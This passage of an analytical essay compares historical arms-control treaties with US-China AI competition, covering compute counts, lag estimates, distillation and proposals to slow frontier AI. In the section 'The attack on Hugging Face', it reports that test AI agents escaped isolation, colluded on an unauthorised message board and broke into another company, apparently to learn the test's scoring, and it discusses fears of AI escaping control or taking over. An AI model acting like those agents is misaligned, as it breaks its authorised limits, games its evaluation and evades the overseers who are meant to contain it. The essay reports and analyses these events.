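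Talk of acquiring nuclear weapons is still far from a weapons programme. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and foreign-policy experts from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their country having its own nuclear weapons on a scale from one to five. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined the United States abandoning their country unconditionally, and to 2.18 when they imagined it threatening to do so unless their country spent more on defence. Nearly half named the American alliance as the main reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. The sample was small, some respondents may have exaggerated to discourage abandonment, and all answered before Trump returned to office. But the gap between the two scenarios is what one would expect if a conditional threat preserves some of the reassurance that outright abandonment removes.

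Allies also hold back because they fear attack or economic punishment while they build an arsenal. Dalton estimates that a new nuclear state would remain vulnerable to preventive action until it had perhaps a hundred or more weapons that could survive an attack. Adversaries might bomb or sabotage its plants, and China has already punished both Japan and South Korea economically over lesser disputes. Like the sanctions Miller describes, these threats deter allies from arming without making them feel safer. They would still deter allies that had lost all faith in Washington.

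Dalton thinks allies may wait for the 2028 American presidential election before deciding whether to seek nuclear weapons, and some might prefer the ability to build a weapon to a finished one. Under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country can legally accumulate much of the necessary material and skill. Its neighbours would then have less time to respond if it decided to build a weapon, and some of them might want the same ability.

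## What happened when a treaty left a rival outside, or was imposed on one side?

Unlike India, which could refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, Germany had no choice about the Treaty of Versailles. In June 1919 the Allies threatened to resume the war unless it signed. Part V of the treaty cut the German army to 100,000 men and forbade tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The navy could keep six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Replacing all of these at the largest size the treaty permitted would have given Germany a fleet of 108,000 tons, about a fifth of the tonnage Britain was later allowed in capital ships alone.

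### Germany's disarmament after 1919

The treaty offered Germany some reassurance, because Part V opened by describing German disarmament as a step towards a general limitation of arms. But the other powers were slow to follow, and France, whose British and American guarantee had lapsed, kept a large army. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over late reparations. The German army could do nothing to stop them, so even an officer with no plans for conquest could find the treaty's limits dangerous.

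Germany began evading the Treaty of Versailles under democratic governments, a decade before Hitler came to power. A German-backed office in the Netherlands designed submarines for foreign navies, which kept the designers in practice. From the mid-1920s German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and tank crews later trained near Kazan. The Soviet Union had been excluded from the Versailles settlement and had no reason to uphold it, so it helped Germany cheat.

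These violations were small compared with what the treaty prevented. Germany could not hide a large army or a battle fleet, and it did not try to build either while its neighbours seemed willing to march in. Allied inspectors left in January 1927, and the last occupation troops left the Rhineland in 1930. After that, the limits depended on the threat of a war that neither Britain nor France wanted. ibiblio's chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II* records that on 9 March 1935 Germany told foreign air attachés that it officially had an air force. A week later it announced conscription, and nobody intervened.

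It is unclear whether better terms would have saved the limits on Germany's military. In December 1932 the other powers accepted Germany's claim to equal rights in principle, within a system that gave security to all. Hitler became chancellor the following month, and his government used the claim to equality to justify rearming. An earlier offer might have strengthened the democratic politicians, or it might have given Hitler a larger army to start with. Pressure did get Germany to sign the treaty and to comply with much of it for about fifteen years. It stopped working once Britain and France were no longer prepared to fight over the limits.

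### Britain's separate deal in 1935

Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, told a cabinet committee in December 1934 that he would have opposed legalising German rearmament if the alternative had been to prevent it. Since Britain had ruled out a war to stop it, he and his colleagues looked for a limit that Hitler would accept. Britain and Germany agreed on one in an exchange of letters on 18 June 1935. The terms, set out in the Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), permanently limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's. That was roughly 420,000 tons, nearly four times the Versailles limit. Germany could also have 45 per cent of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, and could raise that to 100 per cent after giving notice and discussing it with Britain.

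Britain informed France before signing but left itself no time to consider the reply, so historians' frequent claim that it did not consult France needs some qualification. According to Hansard (1935), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister Anthony Eden told the Commons that Britain had sent the French an outline. France delivered its objections to the British ambassador in Paris on 17 June and to the Foreign Office on the 18th, the day Britain signed. Eden also said that the Germans had set no time limit for signing.

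Sir Samuel Hoare, who had just succeeded Simon, argued that the French had done well out of the deal. In a speech printed in Hansard in July (1935), he said that France would have a permanent superiority of 43 per cent over the German fleet, whereas before 1914 it had been about 30 per cent weaker. His figure assumes a French fleet half the size of Britain's (50 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.43). The French navy minister, François Piétri, put the French fleet at 54 per cent of Britain's, which would make the lead over Germany larger.

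But Hoare counted the whole French fleet, and France needed much of it to guard against Italy. If France kept half its ships in the Mediterranean, it would have 27 per cent of British strength left to face Germany's 35 per cent. Piétri said that better relations with Italy allowed him to move some ships north. Relations soured within months, after Italy invaded Ethiopia and the League of Nations imposed sanctions.

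The Press' *Bigger French Fleet* (1935) reported that the naval committee of the French Chamber of Deputies had unanimously resolved that the agreement had annulled Versailles and restored France's complete freedom to build. In October France laid down the 35,000-ton battleship *Richelieu*. With two smaller ships already under construction, this brought its new battleships to 88,000 tons, above the 70,000 that the naval treaties allowed it before 1937. Hoare had assured the Commons that the agreement did not affect the rights of countries outside it, according to another page of Hansard (1935). He was legally correct, but France's rights under Versailles were worth little if Britain would not help to enforce them.

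Hitler denounced the Anglo-German Naval Agreement in April 1939, a few weeks after Britain promised to defend Poland. The German Government (1939) claimed in its memorandum that it had offered to limit its fleet to 35 per cent of British tonnage because it was convinced that war with Britain was excluded for all time. Hitler thought Britain had given him a free hand in eastern Europe in return, but British ministers denied ever offering him one. The German fleet was still well below the limit on total tonnage when he ended the agreement.

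### The test ban that France and China ignored

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France, which had first tested a bomb in 1960, refused to join. China also refused, calling the treaty a fraud; it was about a year away from its first test. President Kennedy offered de Gaulle nuclear cooperation in return for a French signature, but de Gaulle declined. Kennedy also had his negotiator, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

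China exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, six years after France had stopped. Any party to the Partial Test Ban Treaty could have left at three months' notice if events connected with the treaty endangered its supreme interests, but none did. The Soviet Union had the strongest grounds for leaving, since its troops fought China's on their border in 1969.

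The treaty survived because its parties could tolerate Chinese and French tests. The United States and the Soviet Union had each carried out about two hundred tests above ground, and the treaty let them continue underground, where they tested more often than before. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only with safeguards, including strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. A sceptic in Gray's tradition would say the treaty lasted because it restrained so little. That is largely fair, though the treaty did end most of the radioactive fallout from testing.

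### The missile treaty and China

The INF treaty of 1987 was much more demanding. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and opened their bases to each other's inspectors, and inspections continued until 2001. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that used neutron measurements to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

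China had few such missiles in 1987, but over the next thirty years it made them the core of its land-based force. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that over 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. President Putin had complained in 2007 that several of Russia's neighbours were building missiles that Russia had given up, and that year Russia and the United States jointly invited other states to accept the ban. They offered China nothing in exchange for giving up most of its missiles, and China did not join.

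American officials gave different reasons for leaving the treaty. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and its formal notice of February 2019 gave that violation as the reason for withdrawing. When the treaty ended on 2 August, the Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, held Russia solely responsible. But President Trump had named both Russia and China when he announced that he intended to leave, and on 3 August his defence secretary said he wanted to place missiles the treaty had banned in Asia. A government leaving a treaty has good reason to cite a breach by the other party, because a country outside the treaty can't violate it, so the formal notice probably understates how much China mattered.

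It is harder to say whether China's missiles would have ended the treaty without the Russian violation. The United States had tolerated the Chinese build-up for many years because it could still threaten Chinese targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict. Russian cheating removed the main benefit of staying, and China's missiles then made leaving more attractive.

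### New START and the third arsenal

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had already used the one extension it permitted, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for another year. On the day the treaty expired, Trump posted that he preferred "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). On 17 February, RFE/RL reported, a senior State Department official said he knew of no agreement to keep observing the limits informally.

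China was a large part of the American case. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that "it's impossible to do something that doesn't include China". Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno also raised an objection unrelated to China, which was that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

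Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, thought China's nuclear buildup was a reason to keep the treaty's limits. In Foreign Policy for America's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026), she argued that Russia has the capacity and experience to load many more warheads onto its missiles quickly. In her view, the United States would do better to keep Russia under the limits for at least another year while it worked out how to respond to China, rather than deal with both countries' buildups at once.

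The numbers seem to support her. ABC News' *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* gives China 600 nuclear weapons, against more than 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and cites a Pentagon forecast that China will have more than 1,000 in 2030, an increase of about 80 a year. At that pace, China's whole stockpile, deployed or not, would take about twelve years to reach 1,550, the American limit on deployed warheads alone.

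Her opponents can reply that the United States has to deter Russia and China together. If Russia kept 1,550 deployed warheads and China deployed 1,000, an American force of 1,550 would be about 61 per cent of their combined total (1,550 ÷ 2,550), close to the ratio that alarmed Japan's admirals. But warheads do not fight each other as battleships did, and a submarine that survives an attack can destroy the same cities however many warheads the attackers have left. The dispute is therefore about what the American force is for. If it needs only to survive and retaliate, a limit with a margin over China was safe for some years, but if it must match both rivals or destroy their missiles in their silos, 1,550 was already becoming too few.

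China has declined to join arms control talks while its arsenal is much smaller than that of the United States. According to 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, one reason was that openness would expose a small force to a first strike, a concern that may fade as China approaches parity. If it does, China will become easier to include in a treaty just as the United States loses the lead it wanted the treaty to protect.

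### Leaving the mine ban because of Russia

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined, and five of its neighbours left between December 2025 and February 2026. Ichikawa (2025), president of the members' meeting, noted in *Statement by the 22MSP President* that the Baltic withdrawals were the convention's first. The dates and reasons below come from the United Nations' official notices: *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025) and *Poland* (2025).

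| State | Joined | Gave notice | Effective | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war threatens its neighbours' existence |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia disregards borders, and nothing can replace mines |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia is an existential threat, and mines would slow an invasion |
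| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | It must be ready for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit Poland's restraint |

Lithuania's withdrawal notice put the most emphasis on Russia's absence from the mine-ban convention, pointing out that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine even though Ukraine belonged to the ban. But Russia was already outside the convention, with plenty of mines, when all five states joined. Its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed what they expected it to do. They wanted mines mainly to slow down a Russian army, not because they feared Russian mines, and they would probably have wanted them even if Russia had signed the convention.

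The convention's exit rule may have hurried them. A state's withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, the withdrawal is delayed until the war ends. A government that wanted to be free of the convention during a war therefore had to give notice at least six months before the war began. Ukraine was already at war when it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

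All five states also had a security guarantee, but it did not make the limit acceptable. Finland joined the ban in 2012, when it had no military alliance, and gave notice of withdrawal two years after entering NATO. The reason may have been that allied troops would take time to arrive and Finland would have to hold its ground until they did. An outsider can frighten some states into leaving a treaty without bringing it down. The convention still has more than 160 members, most of them far from Russia.

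### When does an outsider matter?

The danger from an outsider depends on how strong it is, how fast it can grow, whether it threatens a party directly and how much margin the parties keep over it. These can be put together in a simple sum. Suppose that a treaty limits each party to *C* weapons, that an outsider has *O* and adds *g* a year, and that a party wants to stay ahead by a margin of *m*. The outsider will use up that margin in

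*T* = (*C* − *m* − *O*) ÷ *g* years.

The party can safely stay in the treaty while *T* is longer than the time it needs to leave and rebuild. The Soviet Union was outside the Washington Naval Treaty, but according to 19FortyFive it had neither the industry nor the money for a large fleet. Its *g* was close to zero, so the naval powers could ignore it, which they could not have done with an outsider that had large shipyards.

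A direct threat raises *m*, because a state that expects to be attacked wants to hold more weapons. *m* rose for the Baltic states after 2022 for this reason, and Russia's stock of mines hardly affected their calculation. Parties to a treaty can face different levels of threat from the same outsider, so it can be harmless to some and intolerable to others.

A complete ban sets *C* at zero, so the parties have no margin in the banned weapon and an outsider is ahead as soon as it builds one. The parties then need a margin from something else. Underground tests provided it under the test ban, and missiles on ships and aircraft provided some of it under the INF treaty. But Latvia told the UN that it had no adequate substitute for mines.

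France and Italy had not accepted the tonnage limits in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so Article 21 allowed a party to exceed them if an outsider's new ships endangered it. The other parties could then build more in proportion. The INF treaty had no such clause, so if the United States wanted to deploy banned land-based missiles in Asia, its only lawful choices were to renegotiate the treaty or leave it.

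Norway does not fit this account well. It borders Russia, belongs to NATO and has given up anti-personnel mines, yet it stayed in the treaty when Finland left, and its foreign minister criticised the Finnish decision. Geography explains part of the difference, since Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and in the far north, while Finland's is about 1,300. But Norway had also hosted the Oslo conference that adopted the ban, and its governments had promoted it for decades. A state that values a limit for reasons unrelated to its own safety will tolerate more danger from an outsider than its security interests alone would justify. Norway's support for the ban would probably weaken if its generals came to agree with Latvia that no other weapon could replace these mines.

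## How does rivalry over AI differ from rivalry over ships and missiles?

Japan's admirals could argue over whether their battleship fleet should be 60 or 70 percent the size of America's because battleships were easy to count. Inspectors later counted missiles too, though with more effort. AI has no comparable unit, so a lagging state may not know how much danger it is in and may assume the worst.

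### Counting chips and training runs

Compute, the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run AI systems, is the nearest equivalent to ship tonnage. Satellites can detect large data centres. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, would currently need the largest data centres and would be hard to hide. They concede that this could change if developers could split training across many sites or use much less hardware.

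Even the present balance in AI is harder to measure than the naval balance was in 1921. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of the top Chinese labs, including chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a figure of five times. The higher figure compares leading labs and the lower one seems to compare whole countries, which may explain some of the difference.

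A limit on training could also become less effective as methods change. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites an estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. The share for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of raw data, is projected to fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026. The share for post-training, which refines the model with more specialised data, rises from about 5 per cent to 55 over the same period. A cap on pre-training agreed in 2024 would now limit only a small part of the work. Lamberth and Scharre describe a similar failure before the First World War, when governments banned poison gas only if it came from projectiles. Germany later released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

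These difficulties strengthen a lagging state's fear. A company can also keep its best model private for months, leaving rivals to guess how good it is.

### A balance that changes in months

Salmond expected fleets to take twenty years to reach the sizes agreed in the Washington treaty. By contrast, the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September.

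A country that can climb to third place that quickly has less reason to give up hope of catching up. But any ratio that negotiators agreed on would probably be out of date by the time their parliaments ratified it. A violator might also need only months to gain an advantage, while inspectors would probably work no faster than they did for ships. On balance, speed makes the fear stronger, because a lagging state that stops work could fall far behind before it learns that the leader has carried on.

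### How far behind is China?

Several groups have tried to measure the gap between US and Chinese AI in months, including ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the UK institute's findings, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers CAISI's work. Some of these groups compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers.

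| Estimate | What it compares | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | Time since an American model reached the same score on an index of many tests | 7 on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | The same index | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models, in cyber skills | Age of the closed models that perform comparably | 4 to 7, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
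| CAISI, spring 2026, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | Tests in five fields | About 8 |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American labs | Epoch AI's lag combined with an estimate from compute | 6 to 7, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow closely |

Epoch AI dates models by their public release. American companies often hold back their best models, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead. Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not China with America. OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. The UK institute's figure covers only cyber skills. These may matter a great deal to a military, but a country could be close behind in hacking and much further behind in science.

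Most estimates of a lag in AI measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Even when correct, they don't show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, which a lagging state also needs to know. The two periods can differ a good deal. Epoch AI found open-weight models four months behind but eight points lower on its index, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's page on the trend. If open-weight models improve at that rate, they will need about seven months to gain eight points.

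Gaps between AI models look much smaller in percentages than in months of work. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. But eight points on Epoch AI's index, which are only about 5 per cent of the leading model's score, represent months of work.

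The estimates also differ on the trend. CAISI found the gap widening, while an independent index in The Decoder's report showed it roughly steady. In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese labs to rent chips abroad and American companies had improved their defences against copying.

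Better measurement might not help much. American naval planners had a ratio between fleets in mind before the Washington conference, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down, nobody had a clear answer. A lagging state can't easily offer to stay far enough behind if the leader can't say how far that is.

### Following closely behind the leader

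ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. Their best-known method of keeping up is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Followers can also buy training data months later at a fraction of the price, read about methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. CNAS (2026) says that distillation bypasses the security protecting a model's parameters, and that once one Chinese developer has used it to improve a model, others can distil from that model. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation.

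IFP estimated that having 16 times the compute should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling, and that distillation lets followers recover about half of that lead. The estimate assumes that the past relation between compute and capability still holds, and there is little evidence on distillation.

For now, this weakens a lagging state's fear, because the state benefits somewhat from every advance its rival makes. A navy could not use a rival's battleships to speed up its own shipbuilding. But the leader can try to close the channel. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic claims early evidence that its defences have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If every channel closed, China's lag would roughly double on ChinaTalk's figures. Japan in 1922 depended much less on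 access that the United States could withdraw.

The same dependence changes the effect of a pause. If American labs held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might not change much. If American labs instead gave up half their compute, they would lose one doubling, or about three months of a 13-month lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down without an agreement and probably stay ahead. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the size of the gap during a slowdown is what matters, and separates the abilities China develops itself from those it gets from the United States.

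If ChinaTalk is right, the leader has less need to offer its rival concessions in return for an agreement. A lagging state would also have less to gain from a pause than it might hope, because the pause would leave it in second place.

### Civilian value and private builders

Limits on AI can restrict civilian uses, whereas a government could scrap a battleship without losing anything its factories or hospitals needed. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, and a ban on all of it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A limit that slows a country's economy also leaves it with less money for defence in later years. Inspection and secrecy also conflict more sharply over AI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control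 because its military and civilian forms are often identical.

But AI's civilian uses also give a lagging state other ways to keep up. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that a country can stay competitive by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy, even if others invent it. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that China leads in physical AI, while the United States leads in building larger and more sophisticated models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model in five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons. Civilian value could make second place at the frontier less alarming if power comes mainly from using AI widely. But if power comes from having the best model, civilian value mostly adds to what states would give up by accepting a limit.

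Private ownership makes the leading state's promises less reliable. The American government owned the ships that Hughes offered to scrap, but private companies build the leading American AI models. Private investment in American AI reached 285.9 billion dollars, according to a Stanford report cited by Caixin Global. A president who signed a limit would have to make those companies obey it, through laws that a later Congress could repeal. Brookings describes Chinese AI as driven more by state planning, so Chinese officials may find it hard to believe that Washington cannot simply order the companies to comply.

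The companies also have their own foreign-policy views. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to secure a "commanding lead" for democracies by 2028, partly to avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. A reader in Beijing cannot easily tell how far this reflects government policy. Private development therefore tends to strengthen lagging states' fears, although competition for customers also leads companies to release models that followers can learn from.

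### Could a small lead become a lasting one?

The most frightening possibility for a lagging state is that AI will speed up AI research. A lab with a better model would do research faster, use the results to build a still better model, and so pull further ahead. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models are already speeding up their work.

A six-month lag could become more dangerous without getting any longer, as an invented example shows. Suppose one lab has reached 6 points on some scale of ability and another is at 0. A lab gains one point a month until it reaches 6 points, and its speed doubles at 6, 12 and 18. The leader needs three months to reach 12, another month and a half to reach 18, and about three more weeks to reach 24. By then the follower has gained only 5¼ points, so the gap has grown from 6 points to almost 19. Yet the follower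 would still reach 24 six months after the leader if nobody interfered.

The leader might well interfere during those six months. It could use its far better systems to sabotage the follower's data centres or break into its military networks, and the follower might never catch up. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those with superintelligence to have "complete dominance" over those without it.

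This would be worse than having a fleet 60 per cent the size of a rival's. Japan's smaller fleet could still resist, especially close to home. Its planners knew roughly what they would face and had years to respond to any new American ships. A state in second place in AI might have neither a useful fraction of the leader's power nor time to respond. In the worked example above, the state valued second place at 30, or at 20 if it expected abuse. If second place meant lasting domination, that value could fall close to 0, and almost any chance of catching up would then seem worth taking.

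### Evidence against a runaway lead

AI breakthroughs have so far spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, several other labs released their own. Merely knowing that something is possible seems to encourage others to try it.

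The measurements don't show a runaway lead either. On Epoch AI's index, frontier models' scores have risen in a straight line since September 2024, at more than twice the rate of models without reasoning. If AI were already speeding up AI research a lot, the line might curve upwards, though this depends on how the index scales its scores. China's lag has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023.

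Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because gradual progress would probably leak across borders, and a losing state would see defeat coming in time to spy on the winner or attack it.

It also requires a way to defeat nuclear weapons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that no AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike. Nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If so, China would remain safe from invasion even after falling far behind in AI, but states without nuclear weapons would lack this protection.

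This evidence makes a lasting lead look less likely, but it comes from a period when research moved at human speed and followers could study the leader's products. Seven months is quick for copying a protein model, but in the example above the leader would go from 6 points to 24 in less time than that. In another chapter of the same volume, Karl Mueller warns that national leaders will act on what they believe about AI. A government might attack first if it expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear forces, even if that expectation was wrong.

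### If every builder fears losing control

Battleships and missiles stayed under the control of the navies and armies that owned them. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence might not, and that this changes the case for racing to build it. They assume for the sake of argument that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system able to defeat every other army would be just as dangerous to its builder if it escaped control. Superintelligence would provide such an advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, leaving engineers little time to learn how to control it. A race could also provoke a rival to attack the project before it was finished, and a successful project could give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government.

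They conclude that states face a version of Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the chance, in one state's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The state should hold back if

*p* > 1/9.

So it needs just over an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. On these numbers, inspections could be quite poor, and the lagging state would not need a security guarantee or a generous ratio.

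### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 made the danger to builders look less hypothetical. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

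Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took about a week to notice that it had lost control of them. In CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, the host Sebastian Mallaby spoke of the "terror" of that period's developments, apparently with this episode in mind.

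The incident supports part of Katzke and Futerman's argument, because OpenAI then showed some restraint without any promise from a competitor. Axios reported in August that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks. But a brief pause by one company is a much smaller step than a state giving up a weapon. The agents were also far from superintelligent, and OpenAI contained them. An official could reasonably conclude either that AI is dangerous or that companies can continue developing it once they improve their security.

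Competition with China created pressure against regulation. After the Chinese AI model Kimi K3 appeared in July, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV.

### When states disagree about the risk

Katzke and Futerman's low threshold depends on both states seeing little value in winning. A state that thinks its engineers can probably control a superintelligence will value racing alone at some number *w* greater than 2, and it should hold back only if *p* > 1 ÷ (11 − *w*).

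| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9.5 | 67% |
| More than 10 | No level is enough |

One state's confidence in the value of racing alone is enough to prevent the agreement from holding. If China valued racing alone at 2 and the United States valued it at 12, the United States would race whatever China did. China would expect this and race too. The result would be the same if the values were reversed. Better evidence about the danger might lower the confident state's estimate of the value of racing alone, but reassuring the frightened state would not lower it.

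Shared danger reduces the need for reassurance but does not remove it, because states that agree about the danger may still dread being left behind. Suppose a state values racing alone at 2, as in the original illustration, but values being left behind at −9 instead of 0. It then needs 56 per cent confidence that its rival will hold back before it holds back too. Terms that made second place safer would lower this figure.

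Katzke and Futerman give an example in which fear of catastrophe fails to stop a race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. It would hold back if inspections brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, or if its own estimate of the risk of losing control rose above 20 per cent.

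In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Both superpowers had reason to fear nuclear war, yet the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other.

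Chinese leaders who feared that their own superintelligence would act against them would have a motive for restraint that Stalin lacked, since Soviet leaders had no reason to fear this from their bomb. But according to Hatz, critics see disagreement about the risks as one of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, so neither government can yet assume that the other shares its fear.

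## What would China need before it accepted a limit while behind?

A bargain with China became a practical question on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

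Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators almost the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without the United States losing its lead.

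China was therefore supposed to join the slowdown but not to catch up during it. Amodei wanted the democracies to keep a large lead so that they would have "the breathing room we need in order to pace effectively", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He wanted the United States to penalise distillation and to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. He considered a worldwide agreement unlikely.

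Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November and again asked Washington to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic would now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also backed three export-control bills, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Between September and November, the plans for slowing American companies and for holding China back both became more concrete.

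### The American fear of being overtaken

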